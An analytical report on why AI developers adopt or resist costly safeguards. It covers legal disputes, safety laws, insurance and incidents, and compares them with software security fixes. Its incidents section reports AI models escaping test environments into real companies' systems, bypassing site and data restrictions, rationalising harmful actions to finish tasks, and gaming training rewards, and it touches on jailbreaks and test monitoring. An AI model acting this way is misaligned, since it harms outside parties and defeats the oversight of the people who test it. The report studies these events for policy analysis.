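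### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, already had a version of Claude with lighter safeguards. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the monitor in Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and can't block anything. The Department's usage policy also allowed offensive cyber operations. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version in 2025, the model refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem.

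For the Department, Anthropic had thus already given up the real-time blocking that other customers complained about. Two contractual bans remained, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. They limited how the Department could use the model but added no compute or latency, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

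The Department held that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. It also denied wanting the banned uses. WFMD, a radio station, quotes the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a ban. Michael took this to mean that Anthropic claimed a right to approve operations. Thayer (2026) defends the Department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty for a military that depends on it.

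If the Department meant what it said, the bans would rarely have stopped it from doing anything it wanted. The two sides were mostly arguing about who would decide the borderline cases. Not having that decision is a disadvantage for a buyer, since a borderline case may come up in the middle of an operation, but it is much harder to measure than a classifier's overhead.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage military systems, or to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with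 Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and the Department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic had signed a two-year agreement with the Department worth up to $200 million. It told the court that the full sanctions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers told it they were worried about the sanctions, and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

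The legal outcome is split because the government relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the sanctions in March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could access Claude once the military had installed it. Lin also noted that agencies had kept discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

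The D.C. Circuit appeals court reviewed a separate designation under a 2018 law on supply chain security. It refused to suspend that designation in April and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found that the Department had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a national security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case.

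In the adoption rule set out at the start, this is negative "revenue unlocked", because the customer pays only if the restriction is absent. Anthropic kept the restriction anyway, two days after a threat that put far more than the contract at risk. That is fairly strong evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a large loss. It should be discounted a little because the multibillion-dollar estimate comes from Anthropic, which was seeking an injunction and may not have expected the government to carry out the whole threat. The restriction also had no downside for Anthropic's other customers, so the company didn't have to worry about losing them to a rival with a better product.

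Other developers may draw the opposite lesson. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Department would still be free to buy from someone else, as Lin stated.

### What the safety laws require

Safety laws can impose three kinds of duty. A disclosure duty requires a developer to publish or report information, and an audit duty requires it to allow an outside check. A performance duty requires the model or its safeguards to meet a standard. Only a performance duty can directly compel a developer to accept a safeguard that makes its model less capable, slower or more expensive.

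California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law doesn't specify which safeguards a framework must contain, but it requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. When Anthropic launched Opus 4 in 2025, nobody outside the company could enforce its Responsible Scaling Policy, but since January 2026 California's attorney general has been able to sue a large developer that breaks its published framework. A developer can still drop an expensive safeguard by changing its framework, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

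In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was a performance duty, though a vague one. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to California's law.

*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

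The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models comes closest to a performance duty. Companies that sign it agree to assess severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and to proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. They set their own criteria for acceptable risk but must give the AI Office their framework and a report on each model. The code lists examples of safeguards, including filtering inputs and outputs, training a model to refuse certain requests, and staging access, and lets developers choose which to use. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks whether or not they sign.

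| Rule | Disclosure | Outside checks | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public framework; incident reports within 15 days | None required | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Public framework; incident reports within 72 hours | None required | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar to the other two states | Annual independent audit, from 2028 | January 2027 |
| EU code, safety chapter | Framework and model reports to the AI Office; incident reports within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |

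The maximum penalties vary widely. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The invented firm at the start of the report lost $5 million a year by running its classifier when no bank asked for it, so a single fine of that size would not persuade it to run the classifier. The EU can fine a large developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for its marking duty. For a firm with $10 billion in turnover, that is $300 million, which would be ample reason to run the classifier if the firm thought a fine at all likely.

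Disclosure can still somewhat affect safeguards. A published framework lets customers, journalists and rivals hold a developer to what it published, and a developer that must report an incident within days has more reason to prevent one. But a company with a weak framework can comply fully with California's law. The EU's marking duty is more specific than any of these rules, since it requires a detectable mark in the output.

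### What insurers have done

Insurance could reward safeguards without a regulator having to choose them. If the invented firm ran the classifier, an insurer that covered the firm's losses could lower its premium by about $2 million a year. This is the same saving already counted as "losses avoided", and it covers only half of the classifier's running cost. Insurance makes the saving certain and visible, but the insurer has no reason to count harm to outsiders unless the firm would be liable for it.

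Insurers have put much of their effort into avoiding AI losses. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion leaves the loss with the business that uses or sells the AI, which gives it a stronger reason to pay for safeguards. But the business still has to work out which safeguards would help, and it won't respond at all if it hasn't read its renewal documents.

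A few specialist firms sell insurance that depends on testing. Armilla, a Canadian company working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that pays for losses when an AI system's performance falls well below its level in an initial assessment. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, links insurance for AI agents to certification under its own standard, which includes tests against attacks such as jailbreaks. These policies come closer than the state laws to requiring a level of performance, since the insurer can refuse a system that tests badly. They mainly cover ordinary failures of a deployed product, such as a chatbot giving customers wrong information, and are designed for losses far smaller than those from a catastrophe caused by a frontier model.

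There is no evidence that insurers charge lower premiums for particular AI safeguards. No public rate tables show what a firm saves by running a classifier, keeping a model's reasoning readable or requiring human approval, and insurers have too few past claims to calculate such discounts with much confidence. Cyber insurers, who had many more claims to learn from, did come to require a specific login check.

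## What incidents changed

In 2025 and 2026, ChatGPT was implicated in harm to young and distressed users, people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others, and several companies' models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. Developers added safeguards after all three. The incidents clearly sped up the adoption of safeguards, but developers were already preparing some of them, and Anthropic took some of its most disruptive steps months before it knew of any incident.

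### Young and distressed users of ChatGPT

Until September 2025, ChatGPT had few protections specific to teenagers. OpenAI meant the service for people aged 13 and over, and trained the model to direct anyone who talked about suicide to a helpline. The training cost very little, but OpenAI later acknowledged that it could become less reliable in long conversations.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, took his own life in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in late August. They allege that the chatbot acknowledged his intent but did not end the session or start any emergency procedure, according to SAN's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT protections after Florida teen’s suicide*.

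A week after the suit, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and said it would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models (*Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, 2025). It released the controls on 29 September. Parents can set hours when their child can't use ChatGPT, and they get an alert if the child may be in distress, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025).

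The parental controls were optional, since a parent had to link accounts with the teenager to use them. Sending sensitive conversations to a reasoning model affected many more people. Reasoning models take longer to answer and use more compute. Some paying customers also complained that ChatGPT was switching them away from the model they had chosen.

In January 2026 OpenAI made extra protection the default for anyone its software judged to be under 18. An adult whom the software mistakes for a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company, according to Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026). Because most users are adults, even a low error rate can affect many of them. If minors held 100,000 of a million accounts, software that caught 90% of them and misjudged 5% of adults would restrict 90,000 minors and 45,000 adults. A third of the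 restricted users would then be adults.

Age prediction also had a commercial use. Reuters reports that OpenAI was preparing to allow adult content, and OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says the system lets the company "treat adults like adults". A firm that can tell which users are minors can restrict them and offer everyone else a less restricted product. Under the adoption rule, that counts as unlocked revenue, and OpenAI might have wanted age prediction even without a lawsuit.

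OpenAI kept and expanded the protections. In August 2026 it combined them in a separate mode that starts automatically for users it knows or believes to be under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The mode adds content safeguards and limits how much ChatGPT may pretend to be human. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky support a separate experience for minors but want evidence that the protections work.

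One news report suggests that safer behaviour reduced use. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had told staff the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and that an internal memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The same message described the strongest competition the company had ever faced, so it's unclear how much of the problem the safeguards caused.

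OpenAI also faced more lawsuits. Panzer (2026), in *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, counts seven filed against it in 2025 over psychological harm. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The October suits came too late to have prompted any of these measures, but they give OpenAI a strong reason to keep them, because it cites its protections for young people in its defence.

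### Grok and images of real people

xAI had deliberately given Grok fewer restrictions than its competitors. From late 2025, users of Grok's account on the social network X had it edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in little clothing. Some of the images were of children. Rival image tools already refused many such requests, so a basic safeguard was technically available, and it would have added little to the running cost. Its main drawback for xAI was the loss of a feature that some users liked.

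X restricted the feature in two steps, while regulators in several countries put pressure on it:

| Date in 2026 | Authorities | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacts X | — |
| About 9 January | — | X limits image editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | — |
| 14–15 January | California discloses an investigation; Ofcom continues its own | X bars all users from editing real people into revealing clothing through the Grok account |
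| 3 February | Ofcom explains the limits of its powers over chatbots | — |

The first restriction probably cost X nothing and may have earned it some subscriptions, but it left the abusive feature available to anyone who paid. Critics called this "monetizing abuse", according to Crowell & Moring. The second restriction also limited what paying customers could do.

Even then, X restricted Grok only partially. According to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*, the editing ban on the Grok account applied worldwide, but X blocked the generation of new images of real people in underwear and similar clothing only where such images are illegal. The editing ban reportedly did not cover the separate Grok Assistant on X. On the morning of 15 January, people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make images of real people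 in swimwear, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). TechSpot noted reports that users could easily get round the new block.

The regulators almost certainly influenced the timing. X had let the images circulate for weeks, but introduced its broadest restriction ten days after Ofcom first contacted it and only hours after California disclosed its investigation (Tech Digest, *Grok AI Blocks Sexualised Images of Real People as Regulatory Pressure Mounts*). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue. Indonesia and Malaysia had also blocked Grok a few days earlier, which lost the company users. X's owner, Elon Musk, had accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship, so the company doesn't seem to have changed its mind about the merits of restricting the images.

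Ofcom called the January measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open. As Ofcom (2026) later explained, Britain's Online Safety Act covers X as a social network but not every kind of chatbot, and the regulator could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images. This made the pressure uneven, so the safeguard was strongest on the public account, where the law applied most clearly and everyone could see the results.

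It was also unreliable. Reuters reported in early February that Grok still sometimes produced sexualised images of its reporters, even when they told it that the person in the photograph had not consented. There is also little sign that the scandal made xAI more careful about other dangers. Six months later, FAR.AI could still break Grok 4.5's safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber attacks for $58.

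### Security tests that reached real companies

Developers test a new model's hacking ability by having it attack a simulated target. They usually switch off its cyber safeguards first, because a classifier that blocked the attack would make the test understate what the model can do. With the safeguards off, the test is safe only if the model can't reach real systems.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained access to three outside organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but an outside contractor's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. In the worst case, a model reached a database with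 several hundred rows of a real company's data.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it started the review and found the first suspicious records. It published the three cases a week later. But the earliest dated from April, and a fourth, found in August, dated from January. The two organisations it had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed anything.

The long delay came from the way Anthropic checked its tests. It had monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs. If a company reviews a random 10% of its runs, the chance that the sample includes at least one of six bad ones is:

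1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

With a 1% sample, the chance is about 6%. Reviewing every run removes this problem but uses ten or a hundred times as much compute.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a classifier the company built to detect attempts to leave the test environment, block the action, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic also moved risky tests to stronger isolation and required outside testers to follow a set of practices, such as checking before every test that the environment is sealed. The classifier avoids most of the measurement problem because it is meant to block attempts to leave the test environment but not attacks on the simulated target.

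Anthropic also gave up some development time. For several weeks, it paused the higher-risk environments it uses for reinforcement learning on unreleased models while it built a similar classifier for them. By the end of August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. After a longer investigation, it concluded in September that its models had interpreted evidence selectively to justify carrying on, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how well these simulations predict behaviour on the real internet, but the 30% rate alone is a good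 reason to keep the new monitoring.

Anthropic went further in October, after much less serious events. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude had, among other things, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. US government agencies ran some of the sites involved. The company judged the real-world impact minimal, but it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The cutoff makes it harder to test how its models behave on the live web, where many customers use them. In early December the suspension was two months old, so it's too soon to say whether it will last.

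Other developers had similar incidents. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and built the monitoring system that adds about 20% to the inference compute it covers. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express. Both companies signed the White House commitment to audits and internal controls in September, but the government can't enforce it, so it is much weaker evidence of change than OpenAI's pause in training.

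Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or paused some of their work but neither was stopping. Anthropic wrote that it wanted the whole industry to adopt a lawful, verifiable way to coordinate its pace. It had accepted some delay alone, but it wanted any further slowdown to include its rivals.

The European Commission acted later. In October Henna Virkkunen, one of its executive vice-presidents, disclosed that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. The office considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It wanted to know about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Formal investigations could open in December or January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales,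 according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to the incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the companies might still have failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. If the exemption covers such tests, a developer could not be fined under the Act for testing a model with poor safeguards, even though releasing the same model as a product with poor safeguards could bring a large fine.

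### How much the incidents explain

A safeguard that follows an incident might have been adopted anyway. Companies also like to announce measures when they are under criticism, which can make an old plan look like a response. The time between the incident and the safeguard, and any earlier plans for it, help show whether the incident prompted it.

| Measure | Delay | Other likely causes | Last known status |
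|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT parental controls | Five weeks after the Raine lawsuit | Work already under way | Expanded in August 2026 |
| ChatGPT age prediction | Five months after the lawsuit | Plans to allow adult content | Part of ChatGPT for Teens |
| Grok editing ban for all users | Ten days after Ofcom's first contact | None known | Unreliable in February 2026 |
| Anthropic's halt to cyber tests | Same day as the first suspicious records | OpenAI's disclosure | Tests resumed by 31 August with new controls |
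| Anthropic's real-time test monitoring | Within six weeks of the discovery | A security campaign since April | In use |

OpenAI's claim that its work was already under way is plausible but self-serving, since a company that has just been sued won't want to appear to concede the point. On 4 August 2025, three weeks before the lawsuit, it had publicly acknowledged that its model sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependence. But Raine had died in April, and journalists had been reporting on other distressed users for months. The lawsuit probably led OpenAI to set a deadline for plans that had been vague. It wasn't the only reason for the work, and earlier harm to users may well have been another.

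Anthropic's case is better evidence that a developer can adopt safeguards that slow its work without an incident prompting it. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system, and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. The same month it began a company-wide security campaign, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused work on most new features. Anthropic did all this before it knew that Claude had entered anyone's systems.

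Anthropic published these details in August, when it had a strong incentive to show that it had been careful all along, but they include dates, numbers and several embarrassing admissions, such as that staff wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms. The company attributes the April campaign to its growing use of agents and to the value of its new model to well-resourced attackers. Theft of the model would have severely harmed Anthropic itself, so self-interest may explain much of the campaign.

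In that campaign, Anthropic had strengthened its own systems, but the intrusions occurred in a contractor's test environment that was connected to the internet by mistake. The company was already willing to put in a lot of effort, so the incidents mostly affected where it directed that effort.

Developers can also learn from a rival's incident. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's disclosure, when it knew of no intrusion by its own models. It found suspicious records on the first day, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's incident alone would have led it to tighten its controls. OpenAI's disclosure probably led Anthropic to discover the problem considerably sooner, since the affected companies had not complained.

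Safeguards for teenagers don't offer a clean comparison either. Meta restricted what its chatbots could discuss with teenagers at about the same time as OpenAI announced its controls, but Meta had just faced a scandal over internal rules that allowed romantic conversations with children. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, went furthest by ending open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, but it had faced lawsuits over harm to young users since 2024. The makers of other image tools offer a better comparison, because they blocked sexualised edits of real people without first having a scandal on the scale of Grok's.

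Some incidents change very little. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, including praise for Hitler. xAI deleted posts, apologised and changed the model's instructions, but launched its next model, Grok 4, a day later. These fixes required little sacrifice, and xAI's safeguards were still weak when the image scandal began that winter.

Anthropic's data retention rule is a more mixed example. In September 2026 the company documented the attack on roughly 50 organisations, but that same month it was exempting eligible business customers from the rule. There is no evidence that the attackers used an exempt account, but Anthropic accommodated important customers despite a vivid example of the danger.

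The amount of harm an incident causes is a poor guide to how much the developer gives up afterwards. The October incidents at Anthropic did almost no damage, yet the company restricted all its internal evaluations. Grok's users harmed a great many people, and X at first responded by charging for the feature. The developer's attitude before the incident seems to matter at least as much as the incident.

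### Customers and outsiders

A firm will probably respond more readily to harm to its own customers, since they can leave or sue and other customers can imagine the same thing happening to them. The ChatGPT cases partly fit this. OpenAI acted within weeks of a lawsuit from a user's family and has kept extending the protections. The people shown in Grok's images were often not its customers, but the users who made the images were, and X protected those users' access until governments intervened.

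The security tests don't fit this pattern. Anthropic stopped them on the day it found the first signs of intrusions, even though the victims were outside organisations and at least two of them didn't know about the intrusions. Pausing a test was easier than restricting a popular product because it took nothing away from customers. Keeping quiet would also have been risky, because the victims were companies that could sue once they found out and Anthropic held a complete record of what its models had done, especially after OpenAI had disclosed a similar case.

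Whether anyone can trace the harm to a particular developer may therefore matter more than whether the victim is a customer. Raine's parents had his conversations with ChatGPT. Women could recognise themselves in Grok's images, which appeared publicly under the name of the account that made them. Harm is much harder to trace when an attacker combines answers from several models, or when a safeguard slightly raises or lowers the risk to millions of people. These cases may have no identifiable victim or obvious incident, even if the expected harm is large.

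Biological weapons are the extreme case, because a developer that waited for an incident before adding classifiers might act only after a great many people had died. Anthropic introduced its classifiers against these weapons in May 2025, without any known attack in which Claude had helped, because its own policy required protection before the danger was certain.

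## Memory protection and processor fixes in software

Software makers have been deciding for decades whether to slow their customers' programs for security. They mostly adopted protections against memory errors only when these barely slowed programs, and often spent years reducing the slowdown first. But in 2018 they switched on fixes for two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, even though the fixes slowed some kinds of work by more than 30%.

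### What a memory check costs

A program keeps its data in numbered memory locations and finds each item through a pointer, which is a stored location number. C and C++, the languages of most operating systems and browsers, let a program follow a pointer without checking where it leads. If a program has room for ten names and tries to read or write an eleventh, it will read or overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which might be a password or the location of the code it is about to run. Programmers call this a spatial error. In a temporal error, the program gives up a block of memory and later follows an old pointer to it, although the block now holds something else. Attackers use both errors to steal data or take over a machine.

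To prevent every spatial error, a program has to record the limits of each pointer and test every access:

first valid location ≤ requested location ≤ last valid location

The comparisons are quick, but programs access memory constantly, and the limits also take up memory and time. *Intel MPX Explained* (Oleksenko, Kuvaiskii and colleagues, 2017) measured these effects on Intel processors with special instructions for handling the limits. In small test programs that did little except read or write arrays, the comparisons added about 50% to the running time. A program that kept storing new pointers took about five times as long, because it also had to store the limits for each one.

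### The 2013 survey

Szekeres, Payer and colleagues (2013), in *SoK: Eternal War in Memory*, compared 14 protections by their slowdown and by whether anyone used them widely. They concluded that protections with an overhead above roughly 10% tend not to gain wide adoption. They added that some people put the limit at 5%, and cited the rules of a Microsoft contest for new defences. These are nine of the 14:

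| Protection | What it does | Average slowdown | Worst case | In wide use by 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | Stops the processor from running data as code | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack canaries | Put a secret value where an overflow would overwrite it | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Address randomisation, partial | Loads data and shared code at unpredictable locations | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Address randomisation, full (32-bit machines) | Does the same for the main program | 10% | 26% | No |
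| Shadow stack | Keeps a second copy of the locations a program returns to | 5% | 12% | No |
| Write Integrity Testing | Limits which data each instruction may overwrite | 10% | 25% | No |
| Control-flow integrity | Limits where a program may jump | 16% | 45% | No |
| SoftBound | Checks every pointer's limits | 67% | 150% | No |
| SoftBound with CETS | Also catches temporal errors | 116% | 300% | No |

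All four protections in wide use had an average slowdown of about zero, and the ten others ranged from 5% to 116%. The survey contains nothing between those groups, so it fits a limit of 1% as well as one of 5%. It doesn't support a limit as high as 10%, because software makers had rejected or ignored every protection that slowed programs by 5% or more. The figures are rough, since most came from the protections' own developers, who used different machines and sometimes different test programs.

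Incompatibility was also an obstacle. Seven of the ten unused protections did not work properly with existing, unmodified software libraries. Szekeres and colleagues considered the overhead of Write Integrity Testing and control-flow integrity low, and blamed incompatibility for their lack of adoption. The 5% figure for the shadow stack came from a prototype that the team wrote to estimate its overhead, so it hardly shows that the industry rejected a finished product with that overhead.

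Address randomisation is better evidence that slowdowns affect adoption, because Linux distributors accepted one part of it and rejected another. Most distributions randomised the location of shared libraries by default. Randomising the main program as well would have closed an obvious gap, but it slowed programs on 32-bit machines by 10% on average, and most distributors left it off. The method and the people deciding were the same, and the main difference was the slowdown. This suggests that the largest acceptable slowdown for an optional improvement to a general-purpose system is below 10%, though it is only one example.

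The protections that slowed programs least also gave less security. Stack canaries don't detect an attacker who can write directly to the return address, and address randomisation fails if the program leaks a single useful address. Szekeres and colleagues listed recent attacks that had defeated both randomisation and non-executable memory. SoftBound with CETS would have stopped them all, but it more than doubled programs' running time.

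Programmers did accept large slowdowns in testing, where the delay affects only the developer, who also gets the bug reports. AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects many memory errors, slowed programs by 73% in the survey and still became one of the most widely used tools of its kind.

### Intel's failed hardware support

Hardware had made memory non-executable with almost no slowdown, and Intel tried to do the same for pointer checks. It announced its Memory Protection Extensions (MPX) in 2013 and put them in processors from late 2015. MPX added four registers (small stores inside the processor) to hold pointers' limits, and instructions to compare a pointer with its limits.

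MPX had only four registers for these limits, so a program with more pointers had to keep the rest in memory and find them through a two-step lookup. Oleksenko and colleagues measured an average slowdown of about 50%, which was little better than SoftBound's and no better than AddressSanitizer's with the best compiler. MPX also missed temporal errors, and it could raise false alarms or overlook real errors when a program did several things at once. Between 8% and 13% of the programs they tested needed substantial changes to run correctly.

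Even a faster MPX would have struggled to gain wide use, because chip makers, operating systems, compilers (which turn source code into programs) and application developers all had to support it. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'mpx-for-linus'*, the note that accompanied its removal, explains that the widely used compiler GCC was about to drop MPX, so anyone could have used it for only a short period. Linux had been the only mainstream operating system to support it widely. Intel had also deprecated MPX by then, according to Phoronix's *Gutting Out Intel MPX Support To Be Finished Up In The Linux 5.6 Kernel*.

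### Meltdown and Spectre

Researchers published the Meltdown and Spectre attacks in January 2018. Both exploit the way processors work ahead. While waiting for data, a processor predicts what the program will do next and starts on that. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker can make the processor read a secret during a wrong prediction and use the secret to choose which item to load into the cache. The attacker then times how long each item takes to read and works out the secret from which item is fastest, because that item is the one in the cache.

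Meltdown let an ordinary program read the operating system's memory this way. The fix removes most of that memory from the program's map of locations, so the processor must switch maps whenever the program asks the operating system for something. The slowdown therefore depends on how often a program asks:

share of time lost = requests per second × extra time per request

If each request took an extra 200 billionths of a second (an invented figure), a program that makes a million requests a second would lose 20% of its time, while one that makes 20,000 would lose 0.4%.

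Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, measured the fixes for these and related flaws on eight processors. Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown*, had tested the first fixes on a supercomputer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

| Work | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Constant requests to the operating system, older Intel chips | Over 30% | Behrens |
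| The same, newest chips | Under 3% | Behrens |
| JavaScript (web page code) in Firefox, old and new chips | 15–25% | Behrens |
| Heavy computation in a single program | Usually under 0.5% | Behrens |
| Opening network connections | 15–21% | Prout and colleagues |
| Writing to disk one byte at a time | 33–50% | Prout and colleagues |
| Scientific computing and neural network training | 16–21% | Prout and colleagues |

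The two studies seem to disagree about the slowdown in heavy computation. Prout and colleagues traced most of it to Intel's new microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, because the slowdown remained when they turned the software fixes off. Behrens compared the same machine with the software fixes on and off, which can't detect a slowdown present in both cases. Prout and colleagues also tested an early version of the microcode, which Intel may have improved later.

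### Why the fixes became defaults

Linux and Firefox turned on most of these fixes by default, although the slowdowns for some work were several times the supposed limit of 5–10%. The simplest explanation is that the flaws broke a separation customers thought they already had. Cloud companies rent parts of one computer to customers who don't trust each other, and browsers run code from strangers' websites next to a user's bank page. Neither product is fit for use if one customer or website can read another's data, so under the adoption rule set out at the start, leaving the flaws open would have cost these firms a great deal of revenue. The protections in the 2013 survey, by contrast, were only expected to make familiar attacks harder.

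Competition discouraged the fixes less than usual because Spectre affected processors from all the major makers, so customers couldn't avoid the whole slowdown by switching. AMD's chips did escape Meltdown and the large slowdown caused by its fix. Machine owners bore the slowdown, but a small number of companies and Linux developers set the defaults. Owners who did nothing still got the fixes through ordinary updates, whereas MPX gave them no protection unless they acted.

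Some owners had good reason to turn the fixes off. Ren, Rodrigues and colleagues (2019), in *An Analysis of Performance Evolution of Linux's Core Operations*, traced most of Linux's slowdowns over seven years to 11 changes, including the Meltdown and Spectre patches. Owners could disable eight of the 11 through settings. Disabling all of them made the database Redis up to 56% faster and two popular web servers about a third faster. But the 11 also included new features and configuration mistakes, so the security fixes account for only part of those gains. How many owners disabled the security fixes is unknown.

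Operators of a closed supercomputer with trusted users and no internet connection have little to fear from these attacks, so they might want to turn the fixes off. But they might need to update the computer's built-in software for an unrelated reason, and the update would also install the slower microcode. Prout and colleagues found that 15–19% of the speed on heavy computation was then hard to recover, whatever settings the operators chose.

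Linux's developers also chose not to apply some fixes in full. One group of related flaws lets an attacker spy on a program that shares the same processor core. On affected chips, complete protection requires turning off hyperthreading, which lets a core run two tasks at once. According to Behrens, Linux left hyperthreading on because its developers judged the risk acceptable given the performance they would lose. They applied the fix for another flaw, Speculative Store Bypass, only to some programs, because it slowed them considerably and the attack was difficult. In January 2022 they applied it by default to even fewer programs. Even during an emergency, then, they weighed the lost performance against the danger of each flaw rather than against a fixed percentage.

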